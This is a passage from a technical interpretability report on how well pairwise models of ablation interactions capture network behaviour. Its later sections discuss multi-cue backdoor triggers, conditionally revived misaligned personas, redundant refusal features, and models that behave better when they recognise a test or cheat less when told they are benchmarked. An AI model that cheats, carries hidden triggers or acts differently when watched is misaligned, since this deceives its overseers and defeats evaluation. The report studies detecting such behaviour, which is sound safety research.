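Only the first four heads change much. Three of the others behave like weak name movers and have about the same effect whether or not the main name movers are present. More than half of the total change comes from L11H2, which normally pushes towards the wrong name and helps only when all three main name movers are removed.

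Ablating only the strongest name mover hardly changes L11H2's effect (the interaction is +0.008, compared with +0.596 when all three name movers are ablated). The rest of the +0.596 must come from pair interactions with the other two name movers or from interactions among three or four heads. Vaidyanathan and colleagues do not separate these possibilities.

Geneticists have long used double knockouts to look for redundancy. Deleting one gene may do no visible harm because another gene does the same job, but deleting both kills the cell, which is called synthetic lethality. When genes work in sequence, like those in Bateson's peas, deleting both does less harm than their separate effects would predict.

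The same reasoning helps with GPT-2's early MLPs when the model completes "from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year. An earlier study had described these blocks of neurons mainly as a chain. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that ablating the layer 1 block lowers the readout by 0.374 and ablating the layer 2 block lowers it by 0.517. Ablating both lowers it by 1.107, which is 0.216 more than the sum of the separate effects. This suggests that each block partly compensates for the loss of the other. The layer 0 block has negative interactions with each of the next three, as expected in a chain.

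### Why three backups can hide completely

Double knockouts fail when three components can all do the same job. Suppose the readout is 1 as long as at least one of three heads works:

| Heads removed | Readout | Drop |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | – |
| Any one | 1 | 0 |
| Any two | 1 | 0 |
| All three | 0 | 1 |

All the single and pair terms in the expansion are zero, and the triple term is 1. Removing any one or two of three heads that do nothing would give the same results, so measuring those removals more precisely cannot distinguish the two cases. Testing every triple is possible but takes a lot of compute, since 144 heads form 10,296 pairs and 487,344 triples.

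The problem comes from always starting with the intact network. If each head is instead on in a random half of the masks, all three are off in one mask out of eight. A pairwise model fitted to these masks explains 86% of the variance, as in the earlier three-switch example, and shows that all three heads matter. It still predicts a readout of 0.125 instead of 0 when all three are off.

Masks closer to the intact network are less informative here, because with each head on 90% of the time, all three are off in only one mask in 1,000. An experimenter can also remove a suspected group first and then test other heads, as Wang and colleagues did, but this depends on choosing the right group.

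### Interactions between groups of heads

Erramilli kept or removed the name movers, backup heads and negative name movers as whole groups. On one prompt template, removing the name movers lowered the readout by 0.463 logits, and removing the backup heads lowered it by 0.350. Removing both groups lowered it by 1.869, more than twice the sum of the two separate drops. If "Bob" had started 1.5 logits ahead, an additive model would predict that "Bob" stays ahead, but the measured drop would put "Alice" ahead.

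The table gives the interactions averaged over eight variations of the prompt.

| Groups | Mean ablation | Zero ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Name movers and negative name movers | 1.83 | 1.68 |
| Name movers and backup heads | 1.08 | 1.27 |
| Backup heads and negative name movers | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| All three groups | 0.32 | 0.60 |

The largest interaction is between the name movers and the negative name movers, and it involves suppression rather than backup. Under mean ablation, removing the negative name movers alone raises the readout by 2.27 logits, because they no longer suppress the name that the name movers are copying. Removing the name movers alone lowers it by 0.30. If these effects were additive, removing both groups would raise the readout by 1.97, but it rises by only 0.14 because the negative name movers have much less to suppress once the name movers are gone.

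Across the eight combinations of groups, weighted equally, the three-way interaction contributes less than 1% of the variance with mean ablation and at most about 3% with zero ablation. But a prediction for removing all three groups, based on the single and double removals, would be off by 0.32 or 0.60 logits.

These interactions are between groups of heads, so they do not show that pairs of individual heads are enough. The interaction between the name movers and backup heads combines every head-level term that includes at least one head from each group. With three heads in one group and eight in the other, there are 1,785 such terms. Only 24 are pairs, and the rest involve three to 11 heads.

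Erramilli's held-out test, described earlier, used 239 masks that removed various numbers of heads from each group. The basic model, which used a flexible curve for the number of heads removed from each group, had an R² of 0.752. Giving each head its own additive effect did about as well, at 0.759. Adding the product of the name mover and negative name mover counts to the basic model raised R² to 0.887, while adding the product of the name mover and backup head counts raised it only to 0.774. Adding all three pairwise products raised it to 0.907.

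The backup interaction helps so little partly because it is strongest when both groups are completely removed, and few masks come close to that. The remaining 9% or so could come from differences between heads in the same group as well as from higher-order interactions. Erramilli ran this test on a single prompt template with mean ablation, so the figures may not hold for other prompts.

### Rows of weights in DNABERT-2

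Each of the two DNABERT-2 components from the start of this report is a row of weights in the output matrix of a layer's MLP, not an attention head or a neuron. The row combines the outputs of all the MLP's neurons into one coordinate of the activation. Ablating it leaves the neurons active but stops the MLP from writing to that coordinate.

Tzanakakis and colleagues ablated these rows while the model predicted hidden parts of human DNA sequences. Removing both rows raised the loss by about 2.01 more than the sum of their small separate effects. When they halved the rows' weights instead, this interaction fell to 0.05. If the interaction were proportional to the product of the two changes, halving both would have left about a quarter of it, or 0.5.

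The curvature of the loss could explain such a steep fall. In the earlier single-prediction calculation, which started from log-odds of 10.8, halving both shifts would reduce the interaction to about 0.01.

To see whether pairs mattered more widely, Tzanakakis and colleagues selected ten rows, fitted models to 78 masks, tuned them on 20 more and tested them on another 20. They used Erramilli's term "observer" for a model that predicts what interventions do. Their richest observer is an ordinary pairwise model with ten single effects and all 45 pair effects. Under full ablation, its held-out R² was 0.790, against 0.581 for single effects alone. When the rows were halved instead of fully ablated, the figures were 0.888 and 0.517.

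The pairwise model also had a smaller average error in all 100 alternative splits of the masks. Its largest pair coefficient belonged to the two rows above, even though these splits excluded the mask that removed only those two. This makes the pair interaction convincing, but the 21% left unexplained under full ablation is harder to interpret. With 55 coefficients and 78 masks, the earlier formula for fitting error gives a factor of 3.5, which would put the true residual near 6%. The formula is only a rough guide here because the fit used a penalty that shrinks the coefficients. No third-order model was fitted to these rows.

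Three rows of the table, all from one layer of SmolLM2-1.7B, show how much pair interactions can vary. The values are increases in loss as a percentage of the intact model's loss.

| Rows removed | Sum of separate increases | Measured increase |
|---|---|---|
| 227 and 161 | 986.1% | 866.6% |
| 227 and 749 | 701.1% | 772.9% |
| 161 and 749 | 289.4% | 2.1% |

A pairwise model based on these figures and the single removals predicts that removing all three rows would raise the loss by about 653%. Tzanakakis and colleagues did not report the measured increase for removing all three, which would be a simple test for a third-order interaction.

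### Pruning heads in Llama

Butler and colleagues tested whether knowing about interactions helps when removing many heads. They took three groups of layers in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct (1–3, 14–16 and 30–32), each with 96 heads. For each group, they measured the model's accuracy on 120 US history questions under 5,000 random masks, which took about two and a half hours on one GPU. They then fitted ProxySPEX to the results, used it to choose which heads to keep, and tested the pruned model on the other 111 questions.

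Choosing heads with ProxySPEX gave higher test accuracy than choosing them with a lasso that had only single effects, at every level of pruning and in all three groups of layers. It also gave higher accuracy than the best of 5,000 random sets of heads. This is practical evidence that interactions matter. It doesn't show that pairs are enough, because ProxySPEX can also use higher-order interactions, and Butler and colleagues do not separate their effect from that of pairs. A full pairwise model would be difficult to fit with 5,000 masks because it would have 4,657 coefficients, and the formula for fitting error would then multiply the residual by about 15.

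ProxySPEX also attributed more of the variance to interactions in deeper layers, particularly interactions between heads in the same layer. The experiment itself creates some of these interactions, because Butler and colleagues set the removed heads to zero and then scaled up the remaining heads in that layer to compensate. Removing one of 17 remaining heads therefore strengthens each of the other 16 by about 6%, even if the heads don't otherwise interact. The scaling rule was the same in every layer, so it does not by itself explain the increase with depth. Using accuracy as the readout can also create interactions. Repeating the test with logit differences and no rescaling would show how much of the interaction comes from the heads themselves.

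## When a pairwise account misses safety-relevant behaviour

Researchers fit and judge pairwise models over many masks, so a behaviour that appears only in a rare combination of features hardly affects the models' scores. This matters little for predicting how much accuracy a pruned network will lose, but much more if the rare combination makes a network deceive its users or stop refusing harmful requests.

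### How much of a joint requirement pairs explain

Suppose a readout is 1 when k particular switches are all on, and 0 otherwise. In the ±1 coding this is the product of (1 + sᵢ)/2 over the k switches. Multiplying it out gives every possible product of the s values, each with a coefficient of 1/2ᵏ. Apart from the constant there are 2ᵏ − 1 terms with equal shares of the variance, and k + k(k − 1)/2 of them are singles or pairs. The best pairwise model therefore explains

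(k + k(k − 1)/2) / (2ᵏ − 1)

of the variance. When all k switches are on, every product equals +1, so the model predicts the sum of the coefficients it keeps, (1 + k + k(k − 1)/2)/2ᵏ. The true value is 1.

| Switches required | Random masks with all of them on | Variance explained by singles and pairs | Prediction when all are on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 in 4 | 100% | 1.00 |
| 3 | 1 in 8 | 86% | 0.88 |
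| 5 | 1 in 32 | 48% | 0.50 |
| 8 | 1 in 256 | 14% | 0.14 |
| 10 | 1 in 1,024 | 5% | 0.05 |

An investigator who saw a figure of 14% would at least know that something was missing. But most readouts also depend on single effects, which can hide the problem. Suppose each of 16 switches adds 1 to the readout when it is on and subtracts 1 when it is off, and the readout gains a further 10 when a particular eight are all on. The variance of this readout is 17.0, and only 0.33 of it comes from interactions among three or more switches, so a pairwise model explains 98%. Yet when all eight switches are on, the model predicts only 1.4 of the extra 10.

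The usual stopping rule would not help here. Single effects alone explain 97.8% of the variance, and adding 120 pair terms raises this by about a quarter of a percentage point. An investigator could reasonably decide that even the pair terms were unnecessary.

A small sample may not contain the important state. With 384 random masks, the number Ma and colleagues used for each prompt, there is a 22% chance that none has all eight switches on. Every readout in such a sample is exactly additive, so the held-out residual is zero.

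The same numbers apply if the eight switches must all be off, but the extra 10 is then harder to discover in an ablation test. The unmodified network has every feature on, so measuring it once would reveal the extra 10 if the switches had to be on. If they must be off, the experimenter has to remove all eight features together, as with the backup heads in the last section.

### Average error and worst-case error

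A small average error does limit the error in a rare state, but the limit becomes looser as the state becomes rarer. If the residual is a fraction R of the variance, and a state makes up a fraction q of the masks, the typical (root-mean-square) error within that state can be as large as

√(R/q)

standard deviations of the readout. In the example, R is 0.0196 and q is 1/256, which gives 2.2 standard deviations, or 9.2 units. The actual error is 8.6. Even a residual of 0.4%, roughly what Ma and colleagues' SAE tests imply after correction for fitting error, would allow an error of one standard deviation in a state that occurs once in 256 masks.

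Comparing the root-mean-square error with the mean absolute error can reveal when a few large errors dominate. The ratio is about 1.25 for errors that follow a bell curve. In the example it is 3.2, because one mask in 256 contributes 86% of the squared error. A high ratio is a reason to look at the largest errors individually, but a ratio near 1.25 is reassuring only about the kinds of mask in the test set.

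Ma and colleagues also report selection regret, a measure that depends on extremes. They use the fitted model to pick the held-out mask with the highest predicted readout. Regret is how far that mask's actual readout falls below the highest among the held-out masks, as a fraction of the range. When they sorted prompts by how much single effects left unexplained, regret roughly doubled from the lowest tenth to the highest in Gemma and Llama, and rose about fivefold in Mistral. Selection regret is more useful than average fit to someone choosing a combination of features, but it covers only the 128 masks held out for each prompt.

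A high average score can also hide an important failure in a network whose algorithm is known. In one of the compiled Tracr programs that detect an A followed by a B, Erramilli replaced the internal variables that record the pattern with an additive reconstruction. The reconstruction matched the original variables with an R² of 0.93 but restored the program's output only to an R² of about 0.55. It was accurate in the common case, where the pattern is absent, but not in the rare case where the pattern is present, which determines the output. A reconstruction with pair terms restored the output completely, since this pattern has only two parts.

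If Dupic, Phillips and Desai are right, the influenza B antibody is a biological example in which the combinations of mutations that work are both the rarest and the most important.

### Behaviours that need several cues

A backdoor is a hidden rule that someone plants in a model through training, so that the model behaves normally until a trigger appears. *LoRAScan* (2026), a paper on detecting such triggers, describes two designs that use several cues. In the first, any one cue activates the backdoor. In the second, the cues sit in different parts of the prompt and must all be present, so incomplete combinations look harmless.

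The two designs have the same variance shares in the Walsh expansion, because swapping "on" and "off" turns one into the other. But adding one cue at a time to a clean prompt reveals every trigger of the first kind and none of the second. *LoRAScan* doesn't measure interaction orders, so the link between the triggers and interaction orders is an inference from how the triggers are defined.

Another defensive study, *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (2026), gives a model eight backdoors, each using three random words to trigger a behaviour such as switching to French or writing in capitals. The researchers remove one backdoor at a time to see whether the others weaken too. If they do, removing known backdoors would help against those whose triggers nobody has found.

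The interaction order of a three-word trigger depends on how the network responds when some of the words are missing. If all three words are necessary, single and pair effects together account for 86% of the variance in the response. If any two words are enough, single effects account for 75%, pair effects for none and the three-way interaction for the remaining 25%. Measuring the response to all eight combinations of present and absent words would distinguish these cases.

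A trigger can also depend on many parts inside the network. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) examines a harmless trigger that makes a model change language. About ten attention heads in the early layers combine the trigger's words, and no single head accounts for more than about 3% of the total effect. If the heads' effects added, together they would supply at most about 30%. The rest could come from other components or from interactions among the heads, which would fit a trigger that needs the heads to act together. We can't tell which from the published percentages.

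The study also found that probes (simple classifiers trained on activations) still identified the language as English through the middle and later layers, even though the trigger's signal was already present and affecting the output. An investigator who chose switches by looking for active "French" features could therefore leave out the features that carry this signal.

Ablation tests on ordinary prompts also miss features that respond only to a trigger. Ma and colleagues selected the 16 most active features on each prompt. A feature of this kind is inactive on any prompt without the trigger, so it would not be selected, and removing it would change nothing. No choice of masks would reveal its interactions unless the prompt contained the trigger.

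### Safety training that holds for one cue and fails for two

Training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, can make it behave badly in general. Researchers call this emergent misalignment and have proposed several ways to prevent it. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found in *Conditional misalignment* that these methods can leave a model that passes standard tests but misbehaves when a prompt resembles the bad training data.

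In one experiment, researchers trained GPT-4o on a mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% ordinary helpful conversations. On the standard questions, fewer than 0.4% of its answers were misaligned. When a system prompt asked for answers in the form of a Python string, the figure rose to 22.3%. This test changed only one cue, so for the trained model the result is a single effect. Finding it requires testing the right cue, but not modelling higher-order interactions.

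Another of their experiments comes closer to a joint requirement. They started with training data that gives GPT-4.1 the persona of Adolf Hitler whenever a certain formatting instruction appears. During training they added an inoculation prompt, an instruction that makes the unwanted behaviour seem expected in that context, so that the model is less likely to adopt it elsewhere. They then asked the trained models for their name:

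- With the formatting instruction alone, seven of the ten trained models answered "Hitler" at most 1% of the time. The average without inoculation had been 31%.
- With the formatting instruction and the inoculation prompt together, the rate was close to 100%.
- Without the formatting instruction, they found no unusual behaviour.

Dubiński and colleagues do not calculate an interaction, but the difference of differences in their results is roughly 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1. This is a pair effect, which a pairwise model could represent exactly if its switches included both cues. The result is therefore strong evidence against testing one condition at a time, but not evidence that pairs are insufficient.

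It may be harder to know which cues to include. Some prompts that resembled the inoculation prompt also revived the persona, and so did some that gave the opposite instruction. One of the similar prompts had no effect on some trained models but produced the persona 90% of the time in others. After training with a different inoculation prompt, a much narrower set of cues revived the persona. A binary variable for whether the inoculation prompt is present would miss most of this variation.

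### Redundant refusal mechanisms

Refusal may depend on several parts of a network that can substitute for one another. *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't* (Prakash, Yeo and colleagues, 2025) reports that some features involved in refusal stay dormant unless earlier ones are suppressed. Testing features one at a time in the intact network would therefore underestimate their role in refusal.

*Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms* (2026) finds a different kind of redundancy in four models. On average, about 36% of the components that feed into refusal reproduced 88% to 101% of the effect of steering all of them. The remaining components by themselves had almost no effect in two of the models and a weak effect in the other two.

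In one of those two models, the smaller set alone reproduced 100.5% of the full effect, so the two sets' separate effects add up to more than their joint effect. This suggests overlap between the sets, but a ceiling could produce the same pattern, because the readout is a success rate and cannot exceed 100%. In either case, we can't tell whether individual components interact in pairs or in larger groups.

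Redundancy can hide the effect of removing a feature without hiding the effect of adding it. *Many Are My Names* (2026), a study of the personas that language models adopt, found in a preliminary check that ablating one SAE feature rarely changed the behaviour it was known to be tied to. The study steered features up and down instead, because adding a signal can produce a behaviour even when several features carry that signal. If three components are interchangeable, like the heads in the last section, removing one does nothing, but switching one on when all three are off has the full effect. However, steering only shows what a feature can do, which may differ from what it does on a normal prompt.

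Some safety-relevant behaviours do respond to single features. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) identifies ten SAE features in GPT-4o that each increase misaligned behaviour when strengthened. Weakening them reduces that behaviour in models that have become misaligned. This qualifies the redundancy results, but the selection process favoured features with strong individual effects, so it would have missed features that matter only in combination.

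### Interventions on test awareness

Models sometimes recognise that they are being tested, and this can improve their behaviour during the test. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* describes experiments on an older model, in which researchers selected 14 directions that seemed to represent test awareness. They suppressed these one at a time in 100 scenarios where the model could misbehave.

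The unmodified model took no misaligned actions, and in more than 80% of cases it wrote that it was being tested. Suppressing any of the 14 directions made such statements less frequent. For some directions, the rate of misaligned actions also rose, usually to between 1% and 5% and at most to 8–9%. Suppressing random features produced no misaligned actions. The effect was smaller in a set of research-sabotage scenarios, and the rate did not rise in a set about financial crimes.

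These results show that individual directions can matter, but not what happens when several are suppressed together. Joint suppression could have a much larger effect than the single tests suggest if the directions compensate for one another, or hardly more effect than suppressing one if they overlap. Anthropic describes the representations as probably complex and multidimensional, which is compatible with either possibility.

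Even pair effects take many runs to measure when the behaviour is rare. Testing all 91 pairs on the same 100 scenarios would take 9,100 runs, and the estimates would still be imprecise. Suppose suppressing either of two directions alone raises the misaligned rate from 0% to 5%, and suppressing both raises it to 15%. The interaction is 5 percentage points, with a standard error of about 4.7 points if the runs are independent. Reducing the standard error to one point would take about 2,200 runs for each condition.

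*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) reports results that could come from an interaction between layers or from a difference between models. Steering one layer barely changed how well three models distinguished tests from real use, while steering three layers together had consistent effects in a fourth model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Measuring all eight combinations of those three layers in Llama would show whether their effects add.

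Test awareness also complicates experiments on other features. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) discusses audits of Claude Mythos 5.2 in which an automated judge with access to interpretability results concluded that awareness of a test had shaped a substantive choice in 43% of the transcripts. cheema argues that Anthropic gives little indication of the size or direction of the effect on behaviour. If that awareness interacts with other features, pair effects measured during an audit may not hold in ordinary use. This is an inference, since the audits did not measure feature interactions.

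### A refusal test where single effects were enough

Some safety-relevant readouts seem to be simple. In the Qwen-2.5-7B experiment described earlier, single effects plus a correction for the size of the intervention predicted refusal with an R² of 0.983, and Erramilli detected no improvement from adding pairwise effects.

The experiment used eight directions, one in each of eight layers spread through the network. Each was the average difference between activations on harmful and harmless prompts. Erramilli ran 401 interventions in all, moving the activation at the last position of the prompt along various combinations of these directions. The fit used interventions at half and full strength, and the final test used 128 new interventions at three-quarters strength on 224 new prompts. The readout compared the log-probabilities of four refusal openings with those of four compliant openings.

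The errors show no sign of a rare large failure. The root-mean-square error was 0.0047 and the mean absolute error was 0.0038, a ratio of 1.24, which is about what normally distributed errors would give. Adding pairwise interactions reduced the root-mean-square error by 1.8% and raised the mean absolute error by 0.3%, so they may have helped slightly with the larger errors, but the change is too small to matter much.

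However, the responses varied little. An R² of 0.983 with an error of 0.0047 implies that the readout's standard deviation was only about 0.036. If this is in ordinary log-probability units, a typical intervention changed the ratio between refusal and compliance by about 4%. Most smooth functions are close to additive over such a small range.

The test strength also lay between the two strengths used for fitting, and Erramilli did not generate full answers. The result supports an additive model for small and moderate changes along these eight directions. It does not show what happens when a prompt contains several unusual cues, or when an intervention is strong enough to turn a refusal into compliance. In contrast, when Ma and colleagues combined 16 steering directions and measured exam accuracy, pairwise terms improved the predictions considerably but left a large residual.

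### Checking the states that matter

Listing the largest held-out errors, as the protein studies suggested, needs no extra runs of the network. But the largest error in a sample may be smaller than the largest error overall. In the 16-switch example, a test set of 128 random masks has a 61% chance of missing the important state, and a test set needs 766 masks to have a 95% chance of including it.

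Sampling near a state of concern makes that state more common in the sample. In his GPT-2 study, Erramilli included more masks with at least two of the three name movers removed, because the backup heads become important in those masks. In the 16-switch example, if each switch is on with probability 0.9, all eight important switches are on in 43% of masks. A pairwise model fitted to many masks sampled this way predicts 9.6 of the extra 10.

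Sampling near one state makes the model less accurate elsewhere. With all eight switches off, it predicts an extra 9.0 when the true figure is zero. Such masks almost never occur in the new sample, so testing on that sample would not reveal the error. An investigator who samples this way should limit the conclusions to that neighbourhood, or keep a separate set of ordinary random masks for comparison.

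Giving severe outcomes more weight in the fit has a similar drawback. If each mask with all eight switches on counts 100 times as much as any other, the pairwise model predicts 9.4 of the extra 10 in that state. But it also predicts an extra 5.4 when only seven are on, where the true extra is zero, and its R² over ordinary random masks falls from 98% to 88%. Pair terms cannot represent a jump that happens only when all eight are on. Once the investigator has identified the eight switches, adding one term for the whole set removes the error.

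Someone who suspects that a particular cue matters can keep it present throughout and refit the pairwise model. A small experiment in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) shows why this can be worthwhile. In one test environment that tempts models to cheat, adding a line saying the environment was part of a benchmark reduced Claude Fable 5.2's cheating from 34% to 7%, but Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. Although peralice calls the work tentative, a researcher studying the features behind cheating in Fable 5.2 would do well to measure them with and without that line.

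*LLM Forensics* (2026) applies the same idea to known triggers. It uses SAE features to map where a harmless language-switching backdoor acts, then tests the features' causal roles. This analysis is much easier when the researcher already knows the trigger.

Fitting separate pairwise models with a cue on and off is equivalent to adding the cue to a single pairwise model as another switch, along with every pair and triple that includes it. With 16 other switches, this covers 136 more interactions but leaves out the 560 triples that do not involve the cue. Holding several correct cues on lowers the order of the remaining requirement, as the table shows for the eight switches in the example.

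| Required switches held on | Random masks with the other required switches on | Predicted part of the extra 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 256 | 1.4 |
| 1 | 1 in 128 | 2.3 |
| 3 | 1 in 32 | 5.0 |
| 5 | 1 in 8 | 8.8 |
| 6 | 1 in 4 | 10 |

Identifying one of the eight cues therefore helps only a little. Each additional suspected cue doubles the number of fits needed to test every combination, so ten cues need 1,024 fits. At 256 masks per fit, that is about 262,000 runs for a single prompt.

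An automated search for large errors can cover more cases. The searcher starts from a random mask, changes whichever switch increases the model's error most, and repeats. When the pairwise model is fitted to all 65,536 masks of the example, this search finds the important state from about 36% of starting points. It does so because the model's small errors elsewhere happen to lead the search towards that state.

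A model fitted to a sample may leave no such trail. If none of the 256 masks in the fit has all eight switches on, which happens 37% of the time, the fitted model has zero error until the last of the eight comes on, so the error can't guide the search. Searching for the highest readout instead would work in this example because each switch also raises the readout by itself. It would fail if each switch lowered the readout until all eight were on.

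### Why no check proves absence

If a behaviour does not appear in 5,000 random masks, we can be 95% confident that it occurs in fewer than about 0.06% of them. A behaviour that needs eleven particular switches occurs in 0.05%, so the sample could have missed it. Each further required switch halves the frequency, so ruling out a behaviour that needs one more switch takes twice as many masks. Directed searches may do better, but whether they succeed depends on the search method as well as the network, so a failed search gives no similar limit.

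Testing every combination of features quickly becomes impossible. There are about 186 billion ways to choose eight features from 100, and an SAE may have tens of thousands. For any incomplete set of measured masks, some function matches all the measurements but behaves differently on another mask. Ruling out such functions requires an assumption, such as a limit on interaction order or a hierarchy in which strong interactions leave traces at lower orders. The most worrying behaviours may break such assumptions, particularly if someone designed a trigger to avoid detection.

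With only 16 switches, an experimenter can measure all 65,536 masks and determine whether the switches have higher-order interactions for one prompt, one readout and one kind of intervention. But another prompt can activate features outside the 16. Ordinary language models have no built-in ceiling on interaction order. A network that does, like the protein transformer described earlier, cannot have interactions above that ceiling on any input, though this holds only on the scale where the ceiling applies.
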